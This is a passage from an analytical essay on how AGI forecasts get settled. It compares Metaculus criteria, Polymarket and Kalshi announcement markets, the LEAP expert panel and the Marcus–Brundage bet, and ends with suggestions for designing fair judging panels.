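The lenient reader has a harder choice, because it is reasonable to believe that Astra could pass all four tests with the right prompt and permission to pause. But even a well-founded belief is not a demonstration, and OpenAI has made no statement about these tests. A reader who is generous about the judges, the training data and the pauses would still have to wait for somebody to have Astra play the game. Only a reader who also waived the demonstration could resolve the question today, and the written criteria would then have little effect on the result.

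Metaculus has not resolved its question on weakly general AI and was still publishing forecasts for it in late October 2026. Its administrators' comment on informed judges leans towards a strict reading, but it covers only the Turing test. Whoever settles a dispute would still have to decide on the use of pauses and the limit on SAT exams.

The question's author and two experts of his choice would decide. A trader on a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, refused to bet on similar terms because the rules relied on agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased. The same concern applies here, since one panel could accept a paused game and lay judges while another rejected both, and each could use the same text to defend its decision.

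## Prediction markets that pay out on an announcement of AGI

Metaculus's question on weak AGI may stay open for years because nobody runs its four tests on one system. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, avoid this problem by taking bets on whether a company will announce that it has AGI, so the company's own statement settles the bet.

### Three rules for what counts

Polymarket has twice offered a bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI, first with a deadline at the end of 2025 and then at the end of 2026. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) describes the current version. Kalshi, a regulated exchange, has one market on when OpenAI will achieve AGI and another on when any company will. Their rules appear in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*, two pages from Solflare, a crypto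 wallet that carries these markets.

| | Polymarket on OpenAI | Kalshi on OpenAI | Kalshi on any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must speak | OpenAI "or an official representative" | OpenAI | Any company with enough press coverage |
| What they must announce | That OpenAI "has created" an AGI | That OpenAI has "attained AGI" | That the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI |
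| Phrases that don't count | None listed | None listed | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI", "toward AGI" |
| Evidence | OpenAI's official information and a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings and 19 news outlets |
| Last deadline | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 |

None of the rules defines AGI, so both exchanges would have to pay if OpenAI announced AGI based on a threshold as low as Forrester's.

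Polymarket's rule is the easiest to satisfy by accident, because it covers remarks by executives as well as formal statements. Kalshi's rule on OpenAI is so short that it doesn't specify whether a statement by the company's president counts as a statement by the company.

Kalshi's rule covering any company is more careful and requires an explicit statement. This prevents arguments over hints but creates some odd cases. "We have built an AGI-level system" wouldn't count, although by most definitions an AGI-level system is AGI. "GPT-7 is an AGI" would presumably count, but a very literal reader could object that it describes a model, not an achievement by the company.

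The same rule covers any listed company. It also covers any private company with a verifiable identity if at least two of the named news outlets have covered its finances or profile. These conditions exclude a company newly registered to win the bet, but not a small start-up that wants attention.

### How the exchanges settle disputes

Kalshi decides the outcome of its own markets. Polymarket uses UMA's Optimistic Oracle, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). An approved person proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's crypto token, some of whom may have bet on the result, vote on it.

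ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of betting rules, gives Polymarket's AGI rule a C because it allows several sources without a way to choose between them. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes the same problem in a market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders argued over whether to follow "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting", both of which Polymarket's AGI rule also mentions.

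Suppose Altman says that OpenAI has created AGI, every newspaper reports it, and the next day OpenAI's press office says he was speaking loosely. Polymarket's rule makes official information the "primary" source, which helps people who bet on No. But Altman is also an official representative, and the rule has no provision for retracting an announcement. Both sides would have a good argument, and the token holders would have to decide between them.

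Traders bet over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared at a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the market first resolved to Yes. It flipped to No after UMA token holders disputed this. People could certainly disagree in the same way about what counts as an "AGI era".

a16z crypto proposes giving these decisions to a language model, with the model and its instructions fixed before anyone bets, partly because a model has no money at stake. For this market it would be wise to choose one that OpenAI didn't make.

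### Whether the September statements counted

| Statement | Polymarket on OpenAI | Kalshi on OpenAI | Kalshi on any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | No | No | No |
| Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Huang, September: "AGI has arrived" | No | No | No |
| Huang, March: "I think we've achieved AGI" | No | No | Probably not |

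Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its press briefing, so he clearly counts as an official representative. But when he said "Welcome to the AGI era", he didn't state that OpenAI had created anything. A Yes bettor would have a stronger case citing his remarks that "we're there" and that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. They could also cite headlines reporting that he said AGI had arrived.

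The case for Yes is reasonable under Polymarket's rule, but the case for No is stronger because Brockman was giving a personal opinion and OpenAI made no formal claim. The same facts count against Yes on Kalshi's OpenAI market, which has no clause about representatives that could support Yes.

The phrase "AGI era" alone would not satisfy Kalshi's rule on any company, which requires an explicit statement that the company achieved AGI. The phrase isn't on the rule's list of exclusions, but that list only gives examples of wording that falls short.

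Huang can't settle either market on OpenAI, because he doesn't represent it. The market on any company is less clear, because he can speak for Nvidia as its chief executive, and the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’* uses the word "declared". But Kalshi requires a company to announce that it has itself achieved AGI, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang credited OpenAI's model. If Altman had posted the same three words about Astra, Polymarket would probably have had to pay.

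Huang's remark in March is closer to the wording because "we've achieved AGI" has a subject, though it's unclear who "we" are. Sherwood News quotes his example, in which Anthropic's Claude might build a briefly popular web service, and TechSpot (2026) adds that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. So he seems to have meant the industry, or people in general, and not Nvidia. Kalshi's market was still trading in June, so either the exchange hadn't counted the remark, or it opened the market afterwards and the remark came too early to qualify.

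A payout rule loose enough to count a declaration by Huang would have little value. Roytburg reports that, by Fortune's count, he had already declared AGI twice before September.

A slightly looser rule about OpenAI could have led to a dispute. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, a 2025 question on the play-money site Manifold, accepted "statements from key executives" made on the model's release. Under the same rule for Astra, Brockman's remarks would have been hard to dismiss. The GPT-5 question had very few traders and stood at 9% in July 2025. OpenAI released the model the next month without calling it AGI.

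### Prices and trading volumes

| Date | Market | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Polymarket and Kalshi, OpenAI during 2026 | 11% to 15% |
| 28 March 2026 | Kalshi, any company before 2029 / 2030 / 2031 | 56% / 57% / 62% |
| 3 April 2026 | Kalshi, OpenAI before 2027 / 2028 / 2030 | 15% / 26% / 44% |
| Mid-May 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | 14% |
| 3 June 2026 | Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | 12% |
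| 8 June 2026 | Kalshi, any company before 2029 / 2030 / 2031 | 64% / 71% / 73% |

The late-2025 range comes from The Information, and the March prices come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). The other figures come from the Solflare, Polymarket and ClearMarket pages.

Polymarket's 2025 market attracted about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume. Struct, a site that lists trades on Polymarket, shows final trades at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No. OpenAI did not announce AGI that year, so the market almost certainly resolved to No.

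The 2026 market is even smaller. By June, 504 people had traded $78,000, while a market on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of that month had drawn over $3 million. Over roughly six days in June, the AGI trades listed by Struct ranged from 16 cents to $104. Only about $9,100 was available to trade against, so one person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price a long way. Polymarket nonetheless attributes the odds to "a deep pool of market participants", in what looks like standard text on the market's page.

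Even so, having money tied up until the deadline can't fully explain the 12% price. A trader who was certain that OpenAI would announce nothing could have bought No for 88 cents in early June and collected a dollar about seven months later. That is a return of nearly 14%, so either few people were that certain or few were paying attention to the market.

Kalshi's prices were also inconsistent. On 28 March, Yes cost 51 cents for an announcement by any company before April 2028, but only 48 cents for one before July 2028. The July contract should have cost at least as much, since any announcement that meets the first deadline also meets the second. A trader who could buy Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49 would pay 97 cents and be sure of getting at least a dollar back. In a busy market, traders would do this until the gap closed. The quoted prices may also have come from old trades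 and no longer been available.

OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft ended in April, which removed a large financial reason to declare AGI. Yet the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 15% on Kalshi a few weeks before the change and 14% on Polymarket a few weeks after it. These figures come from different exchanges, so they can't rule out a small effect. Traders may also have misunderstood the situation. In May, a summary on Polymarket included, as a reason to expect No, that an independent panel needed to verify AGI claims. The market's rules never required verification, and the same summary mentioned that OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their AGI clauses.

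Much less evidence is available about prices after Astra's launch on 3 September. On 7 September, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still included a question about what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. This suggests that Brockman's remarks four days earlier hadn't settled the Polymarket bet, and no formal dispute over them appears to have become public. If OpenAI makes no plainer statement by 31 December 2026, the market should resolve to No.

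### What the price measures

Kalshi's market titles refer to when OpenAI or any company will "achieve" AGI, but the markets pay out when a company announces it. This goes against Metaculus' advice to match headlines to criteria, and people have misread the markets as a result. For example, Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026) reported in February that traders saw a 42% probability that OpenAI "will achieve AGI" before 2030.

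An announcement can happen in two ways. Either AGI exists and the company announces it, or AGI doesn't exist and the company announces it anyway. If *A* is the announcement and *G* is the existence of AGI at the company by the deadline, then

$$P(A) = P(G)\,P(A \mid G) + P(\text{not } G)\,P(A \mid \text{not } G)$$

Two traders can agree that a contract is worth 12 cents for opposite reasons:

| | Trader who expects progress | Trader who expects hype |
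|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI has AGI by the deadline | 20% | 4% |
| Chance that it announces AGI if it has it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it announces AGI if it doesn't | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| AGI exists and OpenAI announces it | 10% | 2% |
| AGI doesn't exist but OpenAI announces it | 2% | 10% |
| **Total chance of an announcement** | **12%** | **12%** |

The first trader thinks AGI is five times as likely as the second does, but neither has a reason to trade with the other. After an announcement, the first would be 83% confident that OpenAI had AGI (10 out of 12), and the second only 17% confident (2 out of 12). The price also leaves out the case in which AGI exists but OpenAI doesn't announce it, which the first trader puts at 10%.

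Forecasts suggest a large chance that a company will announce AGI without having achieved it. On 8 June, Kalshi traders gave a 73% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031. Later that month, the Metaculus median for the first "general AI system", under its stronger definition, was February 2033, so forecasters there put the chance of such a system before 2031 below 50%. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to believe there was at least a 23% chance of an announcement before 2031 without AGI in that sense. This is only a rough indication, because the figures come from different groups of people and a company could use a weaker definition.

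The market on any company is especially likely to pay out without AGI, because it takes only one company to make the claim. Suppose 50 companies each have a 2% chance of announcing AGI before 2029, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

That happens to equal Kalshi's price in June, although each company in the example is very unlikely to make the announcement. The real chances are surely not equal or independent, but the calculation shows how a high price could provide very little information about the leading laboratories.

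Whether a company announces AGI also depends on how it usually describes its systems. In late 2025, The Information found that two Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first. If Google DeepMind did so and described the system by its level on the company's own scale, everyone who had bet on an OpenAI announcement could lose even though AGI had been developed.

### Insiders and the choice of words

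OpenAI's employees may know about an announcement weeks before anyone else. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop their staff from betting on confidential information, when bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Kalshi's rule for its market on any company announcing AGI bars people who hold important non-public information and employees of the sources it uses to verify the outcome. One of those sources is listed only as "company", so the ban on source employees presumably covers staff at whichever company makes the announcement, though nobody can know in advance which one that will be.

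Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. This is true of an employee who has merely seen a draft announcement. If she buys Yes at 12 cents and keeps buying until the price reaches 60, others learn that something is coming, and she takes money only from the people who sold to her.

A prediction market on an AGI announcement works less well when one of the traders is an employee who can edit the draft. He could buy Yes and add a sentence claiming AGI, or buy No and change "AGI" to "AGI-level". The price would turn out to be accurate, but only because he made the announcement match his bet.

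The potential profit in the Polymarket market is too small to tempt a senior executive, though a junior employee might find it worthwhile. Spending $1,000 on Yes at 12 cents would bring a profit of about $7,300, and less in practice because the purchase would raise the price.

A company can have this power over the result without betting. It can settle the market with a one-sentence announcement on a day when its technology hasn't changed, or avoid settling it for years by wording its statements carefully. Brockman's briefing shows how much publicity an executive can get from the term AGI without making a formal claim. A forecaster therefore has to predict what the company's lawyers and press office will allow, as well as what its researchers will build.

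### The case for betting on announcements

One advantage of these markets over Metaculus' question on weak AGI is that they are easier to resolve. People may never agree on whether Astra could pass all four tests, but they can read what OpenAI published about it. The September statements were about as hard to judge as such statements get, yet Brockman's and Huang's both clearly fail Kalshi's strict rule.

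An announcement can also alarm a government or spur on a rival laboratory, whether or not it is true. Someone preparing for those reactions needs to know how likely an announcement is, which is what the market estimates.

For people who want to know about AGI itself, the rule could require the company to name its definition and publish test results that meet it. This would make it harder for a company to trigger a payout with an empty claim, so the price would depend more on whether AGI exists. But it would also bring back the missile problem, because a company might announce a real AGI and keep its test results secret.

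## Forecasts settled by an expert panel or a wager

When a bet depends on whether a company announces AGI, the company controls the outcome. Forecasters can avoid this by letting people outside the company decide. The Forecasting Research Institute asks what a large panel of experts will say about AGI, and a small group of judges will settle Gary Marcus's bet on AI's abilities.

### The LEAP question

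The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists since June 2025. It also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panelists' answers to a two-part question about AGI from April and May 2026. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happens.

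For this question, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a translator charges $60 for a letter, translating it with the system can cost up to $300.

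The 90th percentile matches Google DeepMind's Expert level. The institute bases it on how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs. "Every" is probably the most demanding word in the definition, because a system that surpassed the best lawyers and programmers would still fail if it couldn't match good air traffic controllers. A system that its developer kept secret would also fail. A footnote to the results describes AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which requires better performance but allows exceptions.

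The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that no majority ever agrees this century. The overall chance by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

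So the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts the even-odds date at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions needn't fit together exactly.

The same survey suggests that AI could transform society before most experts call it AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be comparable in importance to agriculture or the rise of humans. By the calculation above, they gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

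### Predicting what the panel will say

Strictly speaking, LEAP's panelists are predicting a vote, so a panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040 but thinks most of her colleagues won't accept it until 2045 should answer 2045. The vote is also rather hypothetical, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project, and nobody knows who its members would be in 2050.

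An earlier LEAP question shows how such predictions can mislead. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A panelist could be certain how AI would develop and still answer 60%, if she expected her colleagues to split 60 to 40 over which description fitted. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* is about this confusion, and the institute reworded its report. The AGI question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability of a majority rather than its size.

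### Why the dates differ

LEAP's panelists answered before OpenAI released Astra, so the fairest comparison is with Metaculus' medians from June 2026.

| Question | Standard | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, most of them within reach of a typical graduate | June 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Long Turing test, expert questions, programming, model car | February 2033 |
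| LEAP, superforecasters | Top-level work in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Metaculus forecast is more than four and a half years later under the stronger definition. Many of the same people presumably answered both questions, so most of that difference comes from the definitions. In LEAP, both groups used the same definition, so the three-year difference between their forecasts comes from who was asked.

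The 17-year gap between Metaculus' median date for "general AI" and the LEAP experts' median date for AGI reflects both causes together. LEAP's date assumes that AGI will arrive, while Metaculus' medians allow for the possibility that the event never happens. Without LEAP's assumption, the gap grows to about 24 years. *Forecasting AGI* faced the same difficulty in separating the causes in February 2025, when Manifold gave even odds of AGI before 2028 and Metaculus, under different rules, gave even odds of AGI by about mid-2030.

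The different definitions probably explain most of the 17-year gap between the forecasts. One successful demonstration could settle the Metaculus question, whereas LEAP requires an affordable product that excels at every desk job, and a majority of experts must then agree that it does. LEAP's definition is easier in at least one respect, because it doesn't require the AGI to assemble a model Ferrari, as the Metaculus question does.

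The choice of respondents could also easily account for several years' difference between forecasts. LEAP also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, a nine-year spread even though the benchmark was fixed.

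The experts may also be too cautious. They expected the longest task at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. To measure exactly how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from the respondents, someone would have to put LEAP's question to Metaculus' forecasters, or Metaculus' question to LEAP's experts.

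### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October and was much more optimistic about AI progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

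At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Both men have promised to donate their own share even if they win, so the result determines who picks the charities.

The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how 2026 systems would do, since nobody has scored them on the full list.

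| Task | Prospects in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Plausible |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Likely |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Plausible |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Close, at least with pauses |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible |
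| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Doubtful |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No good evidence |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Open to argument |
| Convert published proofs into a form that software can check | Likely |

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its paused run through Portal are good evidence for the video game task, though neither shows that it can learn a game at normal speed. The coding task is harder than it sounds, because a system that averages one error per 10,000 lines would write a flawless 10,000-line program only about 37% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it could average only one error per roughly 195,000 lines, a rate few human programmers could match.

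The proof task has a similar problem. Marcus and Brundage suggest testing a system on 20 papers and requiring it to convert all 20 correctly, so a system that handles 97% of such papers would fail nearly half the time. They do make the task easier by limiting it to papers whose background results are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or within easy reach of them.

For creative writing, *Hurtling through 2026* sets a far lower bar, requiring only a simple visual novel about as good as the trashiest ones on sale. Two AI models judged that AI had probably met this bar already, citing games advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the human author suspected that people had done more of the work than the advertising implied. If even this is in dispute, there is little basis for claiming that AI can write at a Pulitzer-winning level.

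Scientific discovery is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's main evidence, alongside AI's continued trouble running a business. The judges would have to decide whether any such result was "paradigm-shifting" and achieved with "little or no human involvement".

### Do the tasks describe superintelligence?

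A system that did every other task would still have to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery for Brundage to win the bet. Forrester's analysts described this kind of standard as superintelligence, and a reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post made the same objection.

There is a good case that the wager sets too high a bar for AGI. Marcus and Brundage say they took their criteria from earlier essays about AGI and about "intelligence on par with leading humans", so the list combines two standards. A system could satisfy most of the definitions in use and still fail to complete eight of the tasks. But the two men claim only that success would be strong evidence of generality, so a win for Marcus wouldn't prove that AGI doesn't exist.

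Marcus had earlier accepted a lower threshold, offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on AGI in which three out of five tasks would have been enough (Marcus, 2022). In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that at least three of those tasks would be achieved before 2030. That forecast allowed five years, compared with three for the bet with Brundage, but the longer deadline can't plausibly account for the whole difference between 96% and 17%.

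### What the judges will have to decide

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement, and the judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A task counts if a system could feasibly have performed it by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if the judges never see it done. Unlike Metaculus' weak AGI question, the bet can be settled even if nobody runs a test, but the judges may then have to guess what the result would have been.

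Developers may tailor the systems to some extent, but they can't use ten completely separate ones. The judges also have to decide how much tailoring is too much.

Readers found other gaps. One pointed out that a single good legal brief could be a fluke, and the legal task, unlike the coding one, doesn't include the word "reliably". Another said that 10,000 lines of code can be a simple website or part of an operating system, and that some languages do far more per line than others.

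A discussion of the film *No Country for Old Men* showed how judges might disagree about the same answer. Readers differed over how clear it is that the killer murders the hero's wife. Marcus, who won't be a judge, said he would count "hard to say" as a great answer for ambiguous films if it came with considerations on each side. Another reader thought the killer's glance at the soles of his shoes settled the question, and that an AI that missed this was "certainly not AGI".

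### The Manifold market on weak AGI

Marcus and Brundage have to agree on specific people to settle their wager. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* used Metaculus' definition and added that "industry experts" had to agree, but didn't name any. The trader who had called such experts biased compared relying on them to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

Another trader asked whether the market could resolve to Yes if experts thought a system would pass the Turing test but nobody had given it the test. The creator replied that it would if he believed the system was weak AGI and most experts agreed, and that he would use common sense to judge whether most experts agreed. This left it unclear what would happen if experts accepted a system that couldn't finish Montezuma's Revenge.

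He also said that he basically expected weak AGI to arrive in time, but had bet on No because he doubted that experts would recognise it. The 29% price in March 2025 was therefore partly a forecast of whether experts would acknowledge weak AGI. His bet also gave him a stake in the answer, although he was the person who would interpret the experts' views.

He planned to settle the market on 1 January 2026. It almost certainly resolved to No, because Metaculus' question was still open and experts hadn't agreed. A separate Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, resolved to No.

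### Judges compared with tests

Judges can refuse to apply a rule in a way its author never intended. Astral Codex Ten discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, whose rules counted anything that prevented him from fulfilling his duties as a loss of power. Being stuck in a lift for half an hour might qualify under a literal reading, but no sensible judge would accept that. Similarly, a judge could accept that Astra can do SAT mathematics without asking how many old exam papers OpenAI used to train it.

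Human judges can also apply a concept that a list of tests fails to capture. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether the first system to meet Metaculus' stronger definition will seem like AGI to the market's creator. In April 2026, the market price implied a 76% chance that the system would not, though only seven people had traded.

This freedom makes the result depend on who the judges are. If 48 of 100 panelists think a system is AGI, replacing three sceptics with three believers produces a majority, even though the system hasn't changed. LEAP's written definition should limit such disagreements, but its panelists would still have to assess performance in hundreds of occupations they have never worked in.

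Adding judges to a panel makes its verdict more accurate if their mistakes are independent. When each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. Experts who read the same papers and use the same products probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

People's standards for AGI can also change before a question is settled. A trader on Manifold's *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"*, a market settled by a poll, predicted that people at the time of the prediction would have considered the AI of late 2025 to be AGI, but that by late 2025 they would say it wasn't true AGI.

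The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving about two dozen markets without a judge. The markets' description of AGI included learning quickly, but they had no test for AGI. A moderator suggested copying the rules of a market based on a demanding Turing test. Traders protested that this would change what they had bet on, and some preferred a test of whether AI could replace a remote worker. The moderator disclosed that he was betting heavily on No.

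### What to fix in advance

The creator of Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* listed his tasks, limited his own stake and offered to publish the AI's answers on request. He resolved the market in November 2025, finding that a single AI could do more than half the tasks. His ruling is weak evidence of AGI in anyone else's sense, but traders knew what he would be judging.

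In *Open Thread 446*, Scott Alexander describes a bet on whether new evidence would shift superforecasters towards the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory. The bet depended on polls over two years, and he kept its terms private to avoid biasing the result. The superforecasters continued to favour a natural origin. Judges who don't know about a bet have little reason to favour either side, but it would be very hard to hide a large commercial contract from the panel that rules on it.

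A good rule for an AGI panel would name the judges and their replacements before anyone bets, and exclude people who hold a stake or work for the developer. The judges would first rule on a few existing systems, such as GPT-5 and Astra, and publish their reasons, so that anyone could compare later rulings with these and see whether the standard had changed. The judges would also vote separately before discussing a case, so that one confident member couldn't sway the rest.

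The rule should specify whether a system has to perform the tasks or only be capable of them, how many attempts it gets, and how much tailoring and human help it can have. It should also set a voting date, the majority required and what happens in a tie. OpenAI and Microsoft published almost none of these details for their verification panel. The terms of the Marcus and Brundage bet name no judges. With a year left, the two men would find it easier to agree on judges now than after one of them is clearly winning.
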